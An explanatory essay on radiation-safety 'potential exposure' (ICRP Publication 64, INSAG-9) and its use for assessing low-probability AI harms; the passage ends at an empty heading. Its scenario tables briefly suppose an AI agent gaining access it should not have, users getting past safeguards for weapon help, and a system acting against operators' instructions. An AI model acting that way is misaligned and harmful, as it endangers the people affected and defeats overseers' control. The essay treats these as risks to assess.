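# Potential exposure: INSAG-9's treatment of possible nuclear accidents as a model for low-probability AI harms

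## What potential exposure means and where the concept came from

In radiation safety, a potential exposure is a radiation exposure that is not certain to occur and that would result from an accident or another departure from normal operation. Specialists developed the concept in the 1980s and 1990s, first for buried radioactive waste and later for nuclear power plants, because they needed a way to set safety requirements for events that might never happen. Two reports explain it most fully. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) published *Protection from Potential Exposure*, usually called Publication 64, in 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Potential Exposure in Nuclear Safety*, usually called INSAG-9, in 1995. INSAG is the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the IAEA.

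An irradiation room is a plain example of potential exposure. It holds a radiation source that can be strong enough to kill anyone who walks in. In the IAEA Bulletin (1999), Jack Valentin, then the ICRP's Scientific Secretary, described a simple door lock for such a room. The door stays locked by default. Two independent sensors check for radiation, and the lock opens only if neither detects any. The second sensor is there in case the first fails.

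On an ordinary day the staff work outside the room and still receive a little radiation, which is a normal exposure. Valentin puts the highest yearly doses in many well-run operations at around 5 millisieverts (mSv; the sievert is the unit of dose). If both sensors failed while the source was active and a worker opened the door, the worker would also receive a dose. Because that dose depends entirely on the failure, it is a potential exposure until the failure happens.

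The ICRP defines normal exposure as exposure with a probability of one, or near one, of occurring at some time. Minor mishaps count as normal, since anyone who runs a plant for long enough will have them. An exposure is potential if an abnormal event would have to happen first, whatever the size of the dose. INSAG-9 notes that a potential exposure may fall outside the usual range of yearly doses and still be within the legal limits. The term applies only before the exposure happens. After that, the exposure is actual, and the problem becomes one of rescue and treatment.

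Dose needs a little more care, because radiation specialists measure it in two ways. Absorbed dose is the energy that radiation deposits in each kilogram of tissue, in joules per kilogram, and its unit is the gray (Gy). Effective dose, in sieverts, adjusts this figure for the kind of radiation and for the sensitivity of the organs it reaches. The formula in the ICRP's *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (2007), or Publication 103, is

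$$E = \sum_T w_T \sum_R w_R D_{T,R}$$

where $D_{T,R}$ is the average absorbed dose to tissue $T$ from radiation of type $R$, and the two $w$ terms are the weights for tissue and radiation type.

Routine doses and accidental high doses cause different kinds of damage. At low doses, the concern is stochastic effects, chiefly cancer, which a higher dose makes more probable but no more severe. For workers, Valentin uses a fatal cancer probability of 0.04 per sievert, so a yearly dose of 5 mSv carries a probability of 0.005 × 0.04, or one in 5,000. Any resulting cancer may take decades to appear.

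Deterministic effects, such as radiation sickness, occur only above a threshold and are certain if the dose is high enough. ICRP Publication 64 (published in Japanese as *潜在被ばくの防護*, 1994) puts the start of these effects at roughly 0.5 Gy received over a short time. About 3 Gy to the whole body kills half of those who get no medical care. Above 6 Gy, practically everyone develops acute radiation sickness and may die of it. These doses are in grays because the weights in the formula above do not apply to deterministic effects. INSAG-9 estimates that a fatal radiation-induced cancer shortens life by 15 years on average, and a fatal deterministic effect by about 35.

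With a potential exposure, it is uncertain both whether the exposure will happen and whether it will cause harm if it does. The second uncertainty is a conditional probability, the probability of harm given that the exposure has occurred. In a room where any entry is fatal, this probability is one, so the worker's safety depends entirely on how improbable an unsafe entry is.

### Two professions and one term

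Radiation protection and nuclear safety developed separately. According to INSAG-9, doctors used radiation extensively early in the twentieth century, before anyone fully appreciated the harm it could do. The people who took charge of protection had to work with existing equipment and habits. They concentrated on operating procedures and on the doses staff were actually receiving. Nuclear safety began later, with large industrial plants. Its engineers knew what had happened to the early radiologists, and they could see that an accident at a large plant might endanger the public. They worked on plant design and accident prevention.

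Radiation protection specialists had limits for doses that people were going to receive, but little guidance on doses that people probably would not receive. Reactor engineers had methods for preventing accidents, but they expressed the results as the state of the plant, such as a damaged core, rather than as harm to a particular person. The two fields also used the word "risk" differently, with one often meaning a probability and the other a probability multiplied by a consequence. An expert group that the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) convened in 1993 recalled that discussions between the two had been "sometimes heated". Its report, *The Meaning and Application of the Concept of Potential Exposure* (1995), describes potential exposure as a possible bridge between the fields.

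According to the NEA group, the idea of potential exposure first appeared in two publications on radioactive waste disposal, an NEA report of 1984 and the ICRP's Publication 46 of 1985. A repository that works as planned may still leak after an earthquake or a stray borehole centuries from now, so somebody has to decide how much that possibility should count.

The IAEA generalised the idea in 1990 in Safety Series No. 104. The report calculated the probability of harm implied by existing dose limits and proposed about the same limit on the probability of harm from potential exposures. This was a radiation protection specialist's solution, and the NEA group noted that it lacked the nuclear engineers' approach. The ICRP included potential exposure in its general recommendations, Publication 60, in 1991. In 1993, Publication 64 became the first ICRP document to include the engineers' principle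 of defence in depth, which uses several layers of protection so that the failure of one does not cause an accident. INSAG decided in February 1993 to write its own report, and in 1995 it applied the concept of potential exposure to nuclear plants in INSAG-9.

The NEA group complained that the commission had written Publication 64 as if the tools for calculating accident probabilities were ready for use, without acknowledging how hard they were to apply in practice. That complaint matters a good deal for AI, where the tools are even newer.

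These documents have very little formal authority. The ICRP, an independent charity that the International Congress of Radiology set up in 1928, can only make recommendations, but by its own account virtually all international standards and national regulations on radiological protection are based on them. INSAG has a narrower role, advising the IAEA's Director General, who wrote in the foreword to INSAG-9 that each state remains fully responsible for the safety of its own plants. Even the IAEA does not always follow INSAG. In 1993 the agency reworded INSAG's objective of preventing accidents "with high confidence" as taking "all reasonably practicable measures" to prevent them. INSAG replied in INSAG-9 that the changes were detrimental and that its own version should stand.

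The agreement between the reports also carries less weight because several of the same people worked on them. Richard Cunningham chaired both the task group that drafted Publication 64 and the NEA group that reviewed it. Two other members of the task group, Birkhofer and Högberg, sat on INSAG when it produced INSAG-9, as did R. H. Clarke, who had chaired the ICRP committee overseeing Publication 64. The documents are best read as the settled view of a small and very experienced group.

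### Three principles and a presumption

The ICRP already had three principles for normal exposure. Publication 60 extended them to exposures that may never happen, and INSAG-9 reproduces the extended text.

The first requirement is justification, meaning that nobody should adopt a practice involving radiation unless its benefits outweigh the harm. Potential exposure complicates this because the harm includes accidents that are very unlikely but very bad. In Publication 64, the commission accepted that the final decision on whether to tolerate such accidents is often political, and added that the authorities should have the power to refuse or stop a practice.

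Under the principle of optimisation, operators keep three things as low as is reasonably achievable, given economic and social factors: the size of individual doses, the number of people exposed, and the likelihood of exposures that are not certain to happen. Only the third is specific to potential exposure. Optimisation stops when a further gain in safety would require disproportionate resources. Reducing potential exposure can also increase routine exposure. In Valentin's example of an accelerator, more frequent inspections make an accident less likely because they catch defects earlier, but the inspectors receive a dose on every visit. Deciding how often to inspect therefore requires weighing the risk of an accident against the inspectors' doses.

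The principle of individual limits exists because optimisation is based on totals, and a good total can hide one person who bears far too much of the danger. For normal exposure, the principle is applied through a dose limit. A dose limit makes little sense for an accident that may never occur, so for potential exposure the ICRP calls for some control of the individual's risk. This includes a risk constraint, which is a ceiling on the individual risk from a single source. The level of that ceiling is disputed. When the IAEA and its partner organisations prepared their Basic Safety Standards of 1996, most member countries thought the methods too immature to justify any number, and the NEA group records that the standards were published without one.

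INSAG-9 states all three principles, then sets justification aside. It says that society's decision to adopt a nuclear activity "goes far beyond considerations of radiation safety", and it presumes that society has already made that decision. The practical part of ICRP Publication 64 makes the same assumption. This is a reasonable division of labour for a safety committee, but it means that INSAG-9's discussion of tolerable probabilities addresses only how safe a plant should be, not whether to build it.

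### The definition since 1995

Later ICRP and IAEA publications kept the concept. The ICRP's *Protection from Potential Exposures* (1997) applied it to "common smaller accidents", including those in irradiation rooms. ICRP Publication 103 kept the likelihood of exposure within optimisation and retained risk constraints. The IAEA replaced its 1996 standards with *Radiation Protection and Safety of Radiation Sources* (2014), and the guidance for applying the new standards still distinguishes normal from potential exposure. Under the IAEA's *Prospective Radiological Environmental Impact Assessment for Facilities and Activities*, an assessor considers both the exposures expected in normal operation and the potential exposures from accidents.

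It is unclear whether potential exposure includes sabotage. The glossary printed in Publication 103 defines potential exposure as exposure that may result from an accident, or from events "of a probabilistic nature, including equipment failures and operating errors", and does not list malicious acts. ICRPaedia's *Potential exposure*, part of the ICRP's online reference work, also leaves them out of its current entry, but it lists an earlier wording that includes a "malicious act" and credits that wording to Publication 103. The IAEA's 2022 safety and security glossary comes closer to including sabotage, because it gives acute potential exposure as an example of a postulated incident and defines "incident" to cover unauthorised acts, malicious or not.

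The hesitation is understandable. An engineer can estimate how often a sensor fails from the record of similar sensors. But a failure rate is little help in predicting what a saboteur will do, because a saboteur picks the moment and looks for the weak point.

### Why try the concept on AI

People who build, buy or regulate AI systems have to make or judge claims that a serious accident is unlikely, often without a record of comparable accidents. Nuclear specialists have dealt with such claims for decades and documented their methods. No published work appears to apply INSAG-9 to AI by name, so the comparison has to draw on broader work on AI risk assessment.

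The natural counterpart of potential exposure is potential AI harm, which is harm that is not certain to occur and depends on an AI system departing from its expected operation. For example, a company might let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, handle its customers' accounts. The agent sometimes gives wrong answers, at a rate the company knows and accepts, and this corresponds to normal exposure. The agent cannot move money unless a human approves, a check that serves the same purpose as the lock on the irradiation room. If the check fails and the agent empties an account, the loss is the kind of event the concept was meant to cover.

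So far the definition carries over well, but "expected operation" is harder to apply to AI. The irradiation room has a written procedure and a known range of yearly doses, so everyone can tell when something abnormal has happened. Nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose AI model is expected to do, and its users keep finding new uses for it. A model might also cause serious harm with every component working, by behaving as its training shaped it to. The definition can still work, but only if the developer states in advance what counts as expected, because otherwise any harm can be reclassified as normal afterwards.

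The choice between the two nuclear definitions matters more for AI than it did for reactors. The ICRP reserves the term "potential exposure" for exposures "to which a probability of occurrence can be assigned", while INSAG's wording requires only a departure from normality. INSAG's version is the better one to borrow, because the ICRP's would exclude AI harms to which nobody can assign a defensible probability, and those are probably the harms that most need analysis. Misuse also has to be in scope, whatever the ICRP's glossary says, since many of the worst harms people fear from AI would be deliberate.

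INSAG-9 presumes that society has already chosen to use the technology, and this presumption applies least well to AI. A government that licenses a reactor has at least decided to have nuclear power. Companies have put general-purpose AI systems into wide use without any equivalent public decision, and people disagree about whether anyone should build much more capable ones. Showing that an accident is improbable enough by INSAG-9's standards will not persuade someone who opposes building them at all, and INSAG-9 contains no argument that should persuade them.

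## Describing a possible accident without reducing it to one number

INSAG gave "risk" a third meaning because radiation specialists and reactor engineers had used the word differently. In INSAG-9, it kept the plain terms "probability" and "consequence" and called their product the mathematical expectation of consequence, or expected value. It reserved "risk" for the full set of possible events, each with its own probability and consequences. It argued that no single number can represent a risk in that sense. The ICRP likewise called risk a "multi-attribute quantity" in its 2021 glossary.

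Even one accident needs several entries because its consequences differ in kind. A reactor accident may expose people to doses that injure or kill them. Evacuating a town, banning food or closing land to farming protects people but also does damage. The owner also loses the plant's output and has to repair or dismantle the plant, whether or not anyone receives a dose.

INSAG objected to a single index of harm mainly because it discards information, and most users then have to go back for the separate figures. It conceded that such an index would be convenient.

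### One death a year on average

Suppose an accident has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in any year and would kill about 1,000 people. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of one death a year, but in any actual year the accident would kill either nobody or about 1,000 people. The NEA group used the same example and called such results "very misleading". INSAG also advised against describing the frequency as "one in a thousand years", because lay readers may think that a thousand years have to pass before the accident can happen.

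The annex to INSAG-9 contains the mathematics. Let $\lambda$ be the expected number of accidents in some period. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of exactly $x$ of them follows the Poisson formula:

$$P(n = x) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^x}{x!}$$

The probability of no accident is therefore $e^{-\lambda}$. The standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how widely the outcomes spread around the mean, is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. Dividing it by the mean gives

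$$\frac{\sigma}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

When $\lambda$ is below one, the spread is larger than the expected value. INSAG concluded that the expected value should not guide decisions in such cases. An assessor should instead state the probability of the event and describe what would follow if it happened.

In the example, $\lambda$ is 0.001 for a single year, so the spread is about 32 times the mean. Over a plant life of 40 years, $\lambda$ is 0.04 and the spread is still five times the mean. The spread equals the mean only after 1,000 years, and even then there is a 37% chance that no accident has happened. INSAG accepted the expected value only for finding the average death rate over periods much longer than the average gap between accidents.

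The following three hazards all have an expected value of one death a year:

| Events per year | Deaths per event | Expected deaths in 40 years | Chance of no deaths in 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 40 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 96% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 40 | 99.996% |

However, INSAG's mathematics does not fully support its conclusion. The formula shows that the expected value is a poor forecast, but not that it is a poor basis for choosing. Someone comparing two plant designs might reasonably prefer the one with fewer expected deaths, even if neither is ever likely to have an accident. The expected value is also a better forecast for a government with many plants than for the owner of one. For 400 such plants over 40 years, $\lambda$ is 16 and the spread is a quarter of the mean.

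The better argument is that people do not judge outcomes in proportion to the number of deaths. INSAG observed that society reacts more sharply to several visible deaths in one event than to a larger total from separate events. It expected decision-makers to need non-linear utility functions, which let the badness of an outcome rise faster or slower than the death toll. Anyone using such a function must first describe each outcome and decide how bad it is, and only then multiply by probabilities.

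### When multiplying is acceptable

For one person and a small dose, multiplying works well. Individual risk is the yearly probability that a given person dies because of the source in question, and it has two parts:

$$P(\text{death}) = P(\text{exposure}) \times P(\text{death} \mid \text{exposure})$$

For the second factor, INSAG's figures imply a probability of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert for members of the public. A dose of 5 mSv therefore gives a one in 4,000 chance of fatal cancer. If the chance of receiving that dose is one in 100 a year, the individual risk is one in 400,000 a year.

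A dose of 100 mSv with a yearly probability of one in 2,000 gives the same result as the 5 mSv event, since one in 200 people who receive it would die of it. But after an accident with doses of 100 mSv, the regulator would be involved and would probably have ordered countermeasures, while the 5 mSv event might cause little disruption. The NEA group therefore accepted multiplying the two probabilities only up to "a few millisieverts". Above that, it argued, a person is unlikely to see a lower chance of receiving the dose as interchangeable with a lower chance of dying from it.

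For nuclear plants, INSAG judged that above a dose of about 10 mSv, evacuation, food bans and the public's reaction increasingly matter more than any one person's probability of death. It expected an accident that gives someone 1 Sv to cause temporary evacuation and widespread disruption of agriculture, and thought these would affect whether people accepted similar plants elsewhere more than the individual risk would. Part of this damage depends on the dose at which the authorities choose to intervene, so INSAG wanted them to set that dose realistically.

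### Societal risk and its curves

INSAG uses "societal risk" to mean the total impact of a possible accident. This includes the risk to each individual and the number of individuals at risk, as well as the cost of countermeasures, lost production and the loss of the plant, so adding up the individual risks gives only part of the societal risk.

Even the health harm cannot always be estimated from the total dose. For small doses, specialists can multiply the average dose by the number of people exposed to get the collective dose, then use that to estimate the number of cancers. Six sieverts of gamma radiation spread evenly over 1,000 people would cause an expected 0.3 deaths, but the same amount concentrated in one person would probably kill them within weeks, because it is far above the threshold for deterministic effects.

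An f-N curve is a traditional way to show more about possible accidents than a single number can. It plots the frequency of accidents that kill more than $N$ people against $N$. Suppose a plant has only two possible accidents, one that kills 10 people with a frequency of $10^{-3}$ a year and one that kills 1,000 with a frequency of $10^{-5}$ a year. The curve starts at $1.01 \times 10^{-3}$, since either accident kills somebody. It drops to $10^{-5}$ at 10 deaths and to zero at 1,000. The area under it is the expected value, 0.02 deaths a year. The curve also shows that half of this total comes from the small accident and half from the large one, which the figure 0.02 alone does not show.

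INSAG found these curves useful for comparing accidents with each other and with natural disasters. It was much less willing to use them to decide what is acceptable, because someone has to choose the line that the curve must stay below, and that choice "seems always to be arbitrary". The NEA group also warned of subjective factors in drawing them. The curves count only deaths, so they omit an accident that kills nobody but forces everyone to leave a city.

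As an alternative, INSAG described grading accidents by the likely release of radioactive material, and so by the scale of the intervention they would require. This measure of severity at least takes evacuation and food bans into account, and it does not depend on how badly the plant is damaged.

### Sorting AI harms into normal and potential

For AI, the first step is to sort harms into normal and potential. If the agent that handles customer accounts answers a million questions a year and misleads the customer in 0.5% of them, the company should expect 5,000 misleading answers. The Poisson formula gives a standard deviation of about 71, or 1.4% of the mean. The expected value summarizes this normal harm well if the errors are independent. They may not be, because one software update could make thousands of answers wrong at once.

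Potential AI harms need the fuller description. Three that people often worry about might begin like this:

| Possible event | What would have to go wrong | Consequences to list separately |
|---|---|---|
| An agent damages another organisation's systems | It gains access it should not have, and nobody stops it in time | Lost data, interrupted services, shutdown of similar agents elsewhere |
| A model helps someone to make a weapon | The user gets past the safeguards, then succeeds in making and using the weapon | Deaths and injuries, emergency measures, new restrictions on research |
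| Operators lose control of a system | It acts against their instructions, and their means of stopping it fail | Anything from a costly shutdown to a global catastrophe |

Each row covers a range of events. An agent that deletes one company's test files and an agent that disables a hospital network both belong in the first row, but an assessor should give them separate entries. Each probability also has to refer to something specific. The NEA group asked assessors to say whether a figure refers to an initial failure, a whole sequence of failures or the final consequence. A "1% chance of loss of control" could mean any of the three, and the number is of little use until the assessor specifies which one, for what system and over what period.

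Whether a harm is potential or normal can depend on how much an agent is used. Suppose an agent does something destructive in one task in a million. For a firm that runs 1,000 tasks a year, $\lambda$ is 0.001 and the harm is potential. For a firm that runs ten million tasks a day, the harm happens about ten times a day, so it is normal, though that does not make it tolerable. The second firm can count the events and work to reduce their rate, while the first has to reason about an accident it has probably never seen.

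Radiation specialists can use 10 mSv as a rough marker of the dose above which individual risk no longer adequately describes an accident. AI has no equivalent dose, but INSAG's idea of grading an accident by the response it requires applies fairly well. An assessor could ask whether the company can repair the damage by itself, whether a regulator would have to suspend the system, or whether people who never used the system would have to change what they do. In the last two cases, a customer's individual risk is not an adequate description of the accident.

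### The AI Act and a scenario method

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the definitions in the European Union's AI Act, defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity. This could mean multiplying the two, or listing possible events with a probability and a severity for each. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, associate the definition with multiplication, which weights severity by probability, so that a more severe harm can offset a lower probability.

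According to *Risk levels*, guidance from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, the legal duties on an AI system depend on its level of risk, and applications such as spam filters have few or none. A single level is reasonable for deciding which rules apply, because a company needs one answer, but like a single number, it does not describe what might happen.

Other definitions in the same article come closer to INSAG's approach. A "serious incident" may involve death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law lists these harms without converting them into one unit. "Systemic risk" covers effects on society as a whole, but it is wider than INSAG's possible accident because it includes harm that is already happening.

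Zanotti and colleagues would divide risk differently, into the source of harm, the people and things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. A traffic control system is risky mainly because its failure could do serious harm. A recommender system on a very large platform may do little harm to each user, but it reaches an enormous number of them. They also argue that some probabilities cannot be meaningfully quantified for general-purpose AI. Before wide release, for example, it was easy to foresee that someone would trick a model into writing malicious software, but hard to say how probable that was. This is another reason to describe risk as a set of events rather than as a mathematical product. An assessor can describe an event without giving its probability, but cannot calculate a product with a missing factor.

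The closest AI counterpart to INSAG's rule is the method that Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) adapted from nuclear power and aerospace in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They object, much as INSAG did, that a single figure for a whole system "loses critical information". Assessors using their method examine the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its access to the world and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they write scenarios that trace the steps from the system to the harm, and estimate conditional probabilities for those steps. A misuse scenario, for instance, might need the probability that the model has a capability, that someone misuses the capability if it exists, and that the misuse leads to harm if it occurs.

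The assessors then place each scenario in one of six bands of severity and one of nine bands of likelihood. The severity bands run from at least one death, or $10 million of damage, to more than 500 million deaths. A standard table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several scenarios concern the same part of the system, the report card shows the highest level, so that minor scenarios cannot lower the level reported for a catastrophic one.

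This last step gives similar risk levels to the three hazards in INSAG's example, which INSAG wanted to keep apart. Over a one-year assessment, an accident with a probability of one in 1,000 and 1,000 deaths is on the border between two likelihood bands, so its risk level is 4 or 5. A single death that is almost certain to occur has level 4, and a million deaths with a probability of one in a million have level 3 or 4. The levels are close because, for these cases, the table works like a coarse multiplication of probability by deaths. Taking the maximum level also hides how many scenarios share it.

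Wisakanto and colleagues' method also records what the levels leave out. It produces a grid that counts the scenarios in each pair of bands, and a log that lists every scenario with the reasons for its rating. These two documents are much closer to INSAG's full presentation than the report card is, so a reader who has to judge a safety claim should ask for them first.

They are also more willing than INSAG to use expected value for the worst cases. They argue that a global catastrophe with a probability far below 1% can still have a large expected harm and so deserves attention. That is a fair reason not to ignore such a catastrophe, but a weaker basis for choosing between two of them when the probabilities may be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

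Ordinary industry uses a similar mixture. MIRI, a group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, in which a former ExxonMobil engineer reports that companies often multiply probability by consequence to get an expected loss for financial risks, but usually rate the two in separate bands for safety risks. The engineer then places human extinction from AI on such a grid, using a survey median of 5–10%, and acknowledges that this is the total risk for the whole field, not the yearly risk of one project.

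### Harms that build up slowly

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for AI harms in accidents. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares AI with PFAS, synthetic chemicals that spread into food packaging and drinking water before the public knew their effects. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found signs that low doses enlarged the livers of rats, and the company suppressed the evidence. The essay's AI example is a hiring system that never rejects anyone outright but consistently ranks certain candidates lower. Over time, the effect can be as serious as a rejection, but it is much harder to see and has no identifiable accident date.

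The hiring system does its damage in ordinary use, so it belongs in the category of normal exposure, and asking for its accident probability would be a mistake. The useful questions are how much each candidate loses, how many candidates there are and what it would cost to reduce the effect. Multiplying is also much safer here, because there are many events and the average is informative.

The radiation version of the category nevertheless depends on a unit of dose and an agreed relation between dose and harm, and AI has neither. Even radiation specialists have had to defend their standard model, which assumes that any dose, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. In 2025 President Trump ordered the US nuclear regulator to reconsider it. The essay notes that different assumptions about low doses can change a risk estimate by orders of magnitude. Nobody has a comparable curve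 for a lowered ranking or for years of slightly bad advice. Even the rate of harm may be unknown, since a harm can be almost certain to occur and still go unmeasured, as the harm from PFAS did for decades.

Slow harms can also change character as they spread. Wisakanto and colleagues describe biased medical diagnoses that accumulate, reach other hospitals through similar models and become harder to remove as doctors adapt their practice to them. A slow change can also make an accident more likely. If the staff who approve the account agent's transfers find that it is nearly always right, they may gradually stop reading the requests. Each unread request is harmless, but the probability that the agent empties an account has risen, and an estimate recorded a year earlier is now too low.

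## Deciding how improbable an accident must be

An estimate of an accident's probability is useful to a regulator only if somebody has decided how high that probability may be. INSAG first worked out how much risk an individual could reasonably bear, then asked whether society would tolerate accidents as often as that limit allowed. For both accidents it considered, the second test was stricter.

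### From dose limits to accident probabilities

INSAG started from the harm that regulators already accept in normal operation. The ICRP's dose limit for a member of the public is 1 mSv a year from all regulated sources together. At a fatal cancer probability of 5% per sievert, a person exposed at that limit has a yearly probability of premature death of about $5 \times 10^{-5}$. INSAG argued that restrictions on potential exposure should hold risk to a similar level. It concluded that a single installation should not expose any member of the public to a yearly probability of death above $10^{-5}$, or one in 100,000.

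The last step is a judgement, and INSAG wrote only that the figure "seems appropriate". Some specialists had suggested a looser limit for cancer deaths, which come much later than deaths from radiation sickness. INSAG declined because the years of life lost differ by a factor of less than three. It suspected the looser limit had been suggested mainly because late deaths are less apparent.

The individual limit gives a maximum yearly probability for an accident of any size:

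$$P_{\max} = \frac{10^{-5}}{P(\text{death} \mid \text{dose})}$$

A dose of 100 mSv carries a $5 \times 10^{-3}$ chance of death, so the limit would allow such an accident to have a yearly probability of $2 \times 10^{-3}$. Over a plant life of 40 years, the probability of at least one such accident is $1 - e^{-0.08}$, or about 8%, which INSAG rounded to one in ten. INSAG thought this "would probably not be tolerable" for an accident that brings in the regulator and requires local countermeasures, so it asked for a yearly probability of no more than about $10^{-4}$, which reduces the 40-year probability to 0.4%.

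INSAG put the probability of fatal cancer from a 1 Sv dose near 0.1, double the usual 5% per sievert. ICRP Publication 64 explains that the usual figure is halved to account for low doses received slowly. The individual limit would allow an accident causing this dose at a probability of $10^{-4}$ a year, but INSAG expected society to require about $10^{-5}$ because such an accident would also disrupt life around the plant.

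INSAG cut the allowed probability by a factor of 20 for the smaller accident and only 10 for the larger one, although the larger one does more damage to society. It gave no formula for either reduction. The figures are rounded judgements, and a twofold difference between them means little. The method is easier to defend than the figures. INSAG calculated what the individual limit allows, converted it into a probability over the life of the plant, and asked whether people would accept that probability.

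### The ICRP's figures for single accidents

ICRP Publication 64 had already suggested yearly probabilities for accidents of different severity. Each range applies to a sequence of events, or a group of similar sequences, that ends in a dose of the given kind:

| What the dose could do | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Small enough to treat as part of normal exposure | $10^{-1}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
| Above the dose limits, but with stochastic effects only | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
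| Some deterministic effects | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| Possible death from the dose | below $10^{-6}$ |

The second range spans a factor of 1,000, so it gives regulators little guidance by itself. The ICRP intended them to choose a constraint within each range, taking account of the benefits of the practice. It also said they could use the figures provisionally where there was no operating experience, then revise them as experience accumulated. The table covers only risks to individuals, and the ICRP expected other constraints for accidents that disrupt society.

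For accidents that affect one or a few people, ICRP Publication 76 has a simpler rule, which Valentin set out in the IAEA Bulletin. It caps each person's risk at a level called the reference risk. For workers, this level is one in 5,000, or $2 \times 10^{-4}$, which corresponds to a yearly dose of 5 mSv. Any unsafe entry into the irradiation room is fatal, so the yearly probability of one must stay below $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

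The reference risk for the public is $5 \times 10^{-6}$, based on a yearly dose of 0.1 mSv. This is half of INSAG's limit and one-fortieth of the workers' figure. The rule also covers nonfatal injuries. ICRP 76 suggests a weight of 0.25 for these, so an accident in which a worker would certainly lose a finger could have a yearly probability of up to $8 \times 10^{-4}$.

### Whether to write the numbers into law

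Doubts about methods kept numerical risk criteria out of the Basic Safety Standards. The NEA group also recorded a disagreement over whether any single set of values could suit everything from a reactor to a small sealed source.

Supporters argued that legal limits were the best way to ensure that the concept of potential exposure was put into practice, and some countries already used such limits for waste disposal. But limits on risk are hard to enforce. A regulator needs a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which combines the failure rates of components into accident probabilities. It then has to specify how it will judge the assessment, check the data case by case and defend every assumption against legal challenge. The ICRP had a similar worry about a limit on a person's total risk from all sources, which Publication 64 describes as hard to choose and even harder to enforce.

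The NEA group preferred to regulate through indicators that an inspector can test or measure, such as equipment reliability. Radiation protection already worked this way. For example, regulators limit what a plant discharges because they do not measure the dose to each neighbour directly. The group wanted PSA to support the approval of a plant but not to be part of it. It admitted that engineering requirements do not correspond one to one with risk, so a plant could meet all of them and still be less safe than they imply.

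### Nuclear safety goals in 2026

Regulators have since become much more willing to publish numbers, but they disagree about what the numbers are for. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, report a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. Most countries' criteria concern the state of the plant, typically around $10^{-5}$ a year for core damage and $10^{-6}$ for a large release. Fewer countries have a figure for the risk to a person:

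| Country | Yearly risk of death to one person off-site | Use of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$ | New facilities should meet at least the first; the regulator generally does not seek improvements beyond the second |
| Netherlands | $10^{-6}$ | Regulator's criterion, which includes later cancer deaths |
| South Korea | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for early deaths, $10^{-6}$ for later ones | Regulator's criterion for each reactor |
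| United States | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for early deaths, $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for cancer | Goals that support simpler measures of plant safety |

INSAG's $10^{-5}$ falls between the two British figures and is looser than all the others. Regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden specify no such numbers, though Swedish operators have to set and justify their own.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its figures on the risks people already face rather than on a dose limit. It said that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's risk of accidental death, and set the same percentage for cancer. This approach is easier to apply to AI, which has no equivalent of the dose limit but can cause deaths that statisticians already count.

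The Netherlands and Britain also have criteria for accidents that kill many people. In the Netherlands, the yearly probability of an accident with $n$ deaths, for $n$ above 10, should not exceed $10^{-3}/n^2$. The limit is $10^{-7}$ for 100 deaths and $10^{-9}$ for 1,000, so ten times as many deaths require a probability 100 times lower. This formula is an example of the non-linear judgement INSAG expected decision-makers to need. For 100 deaths, Gordon and colleagues list British figures of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-7}$.

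In March 2026, the NRC approved Part 53, an optional route for licensing reactors that gives applicants in the United States more say in how they assess risk. According to *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a commentary by the law firm K&L Gates, applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, and the objectives are not a "real-time requirement" that a plant must continuously demonstrate. The final rule leaves out the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", and the NRC refers applicants to its existing radiation standards instead. Some fixed requirements remain. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) describes a limit of 25 rem (250 mSv) over two hours at the site boundary for the accidents that a plant's design must withstand. For other events, the NRC must find the applicant's risk measures acceptable.

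### A hypothetical hospital

Suppose that a hospital uses an AI agent to manage beds, test results and medication orders. If the agent fails badly, each patient in the hospital has a one in 1,000 chance of dying as a result. With INSAG's individual limit of $10^{-5}$ a year, the failure could have a yearly probability of

$$\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-3}} = 10^{-2}$$

A 1% chance of failure each year amounts to about 10% over ten years, though the annual figure may sound acceptable to the hospital's managers. If 50 hospitals each run an independent service of this kind, the probability that at least one fails in a given year is $1 - e^{-0.5}$, or about 39%. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, each failure would cause one death on average, as well as cancelled operations and diverted ambulances.

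The calculation also assumes a patient in the hospital all year, much as INSAG's calculation assumes someone who lives near the plant. A patient who stays for one week has a one in 52 chance of being there when the agent fails. For that patient, the individual limit would allow a failure about every two years, which no health ministry would accept.

The societal criterion therefore sets the limit, and someone has to choose its value. If a regulator wanted no more than a 10% chance of at least one failure among the 50 services over ten years, each service would need a yearly failure probability of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 50 times stricter than the individual limit. The developer of one service could not calculate this figure alone, because it depends on how many other services exist. The calculation also assumes that the services fail independently, but 50 copies of one model might all fail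 on the same day.

### Probabilities and capability thresholds in AI rules

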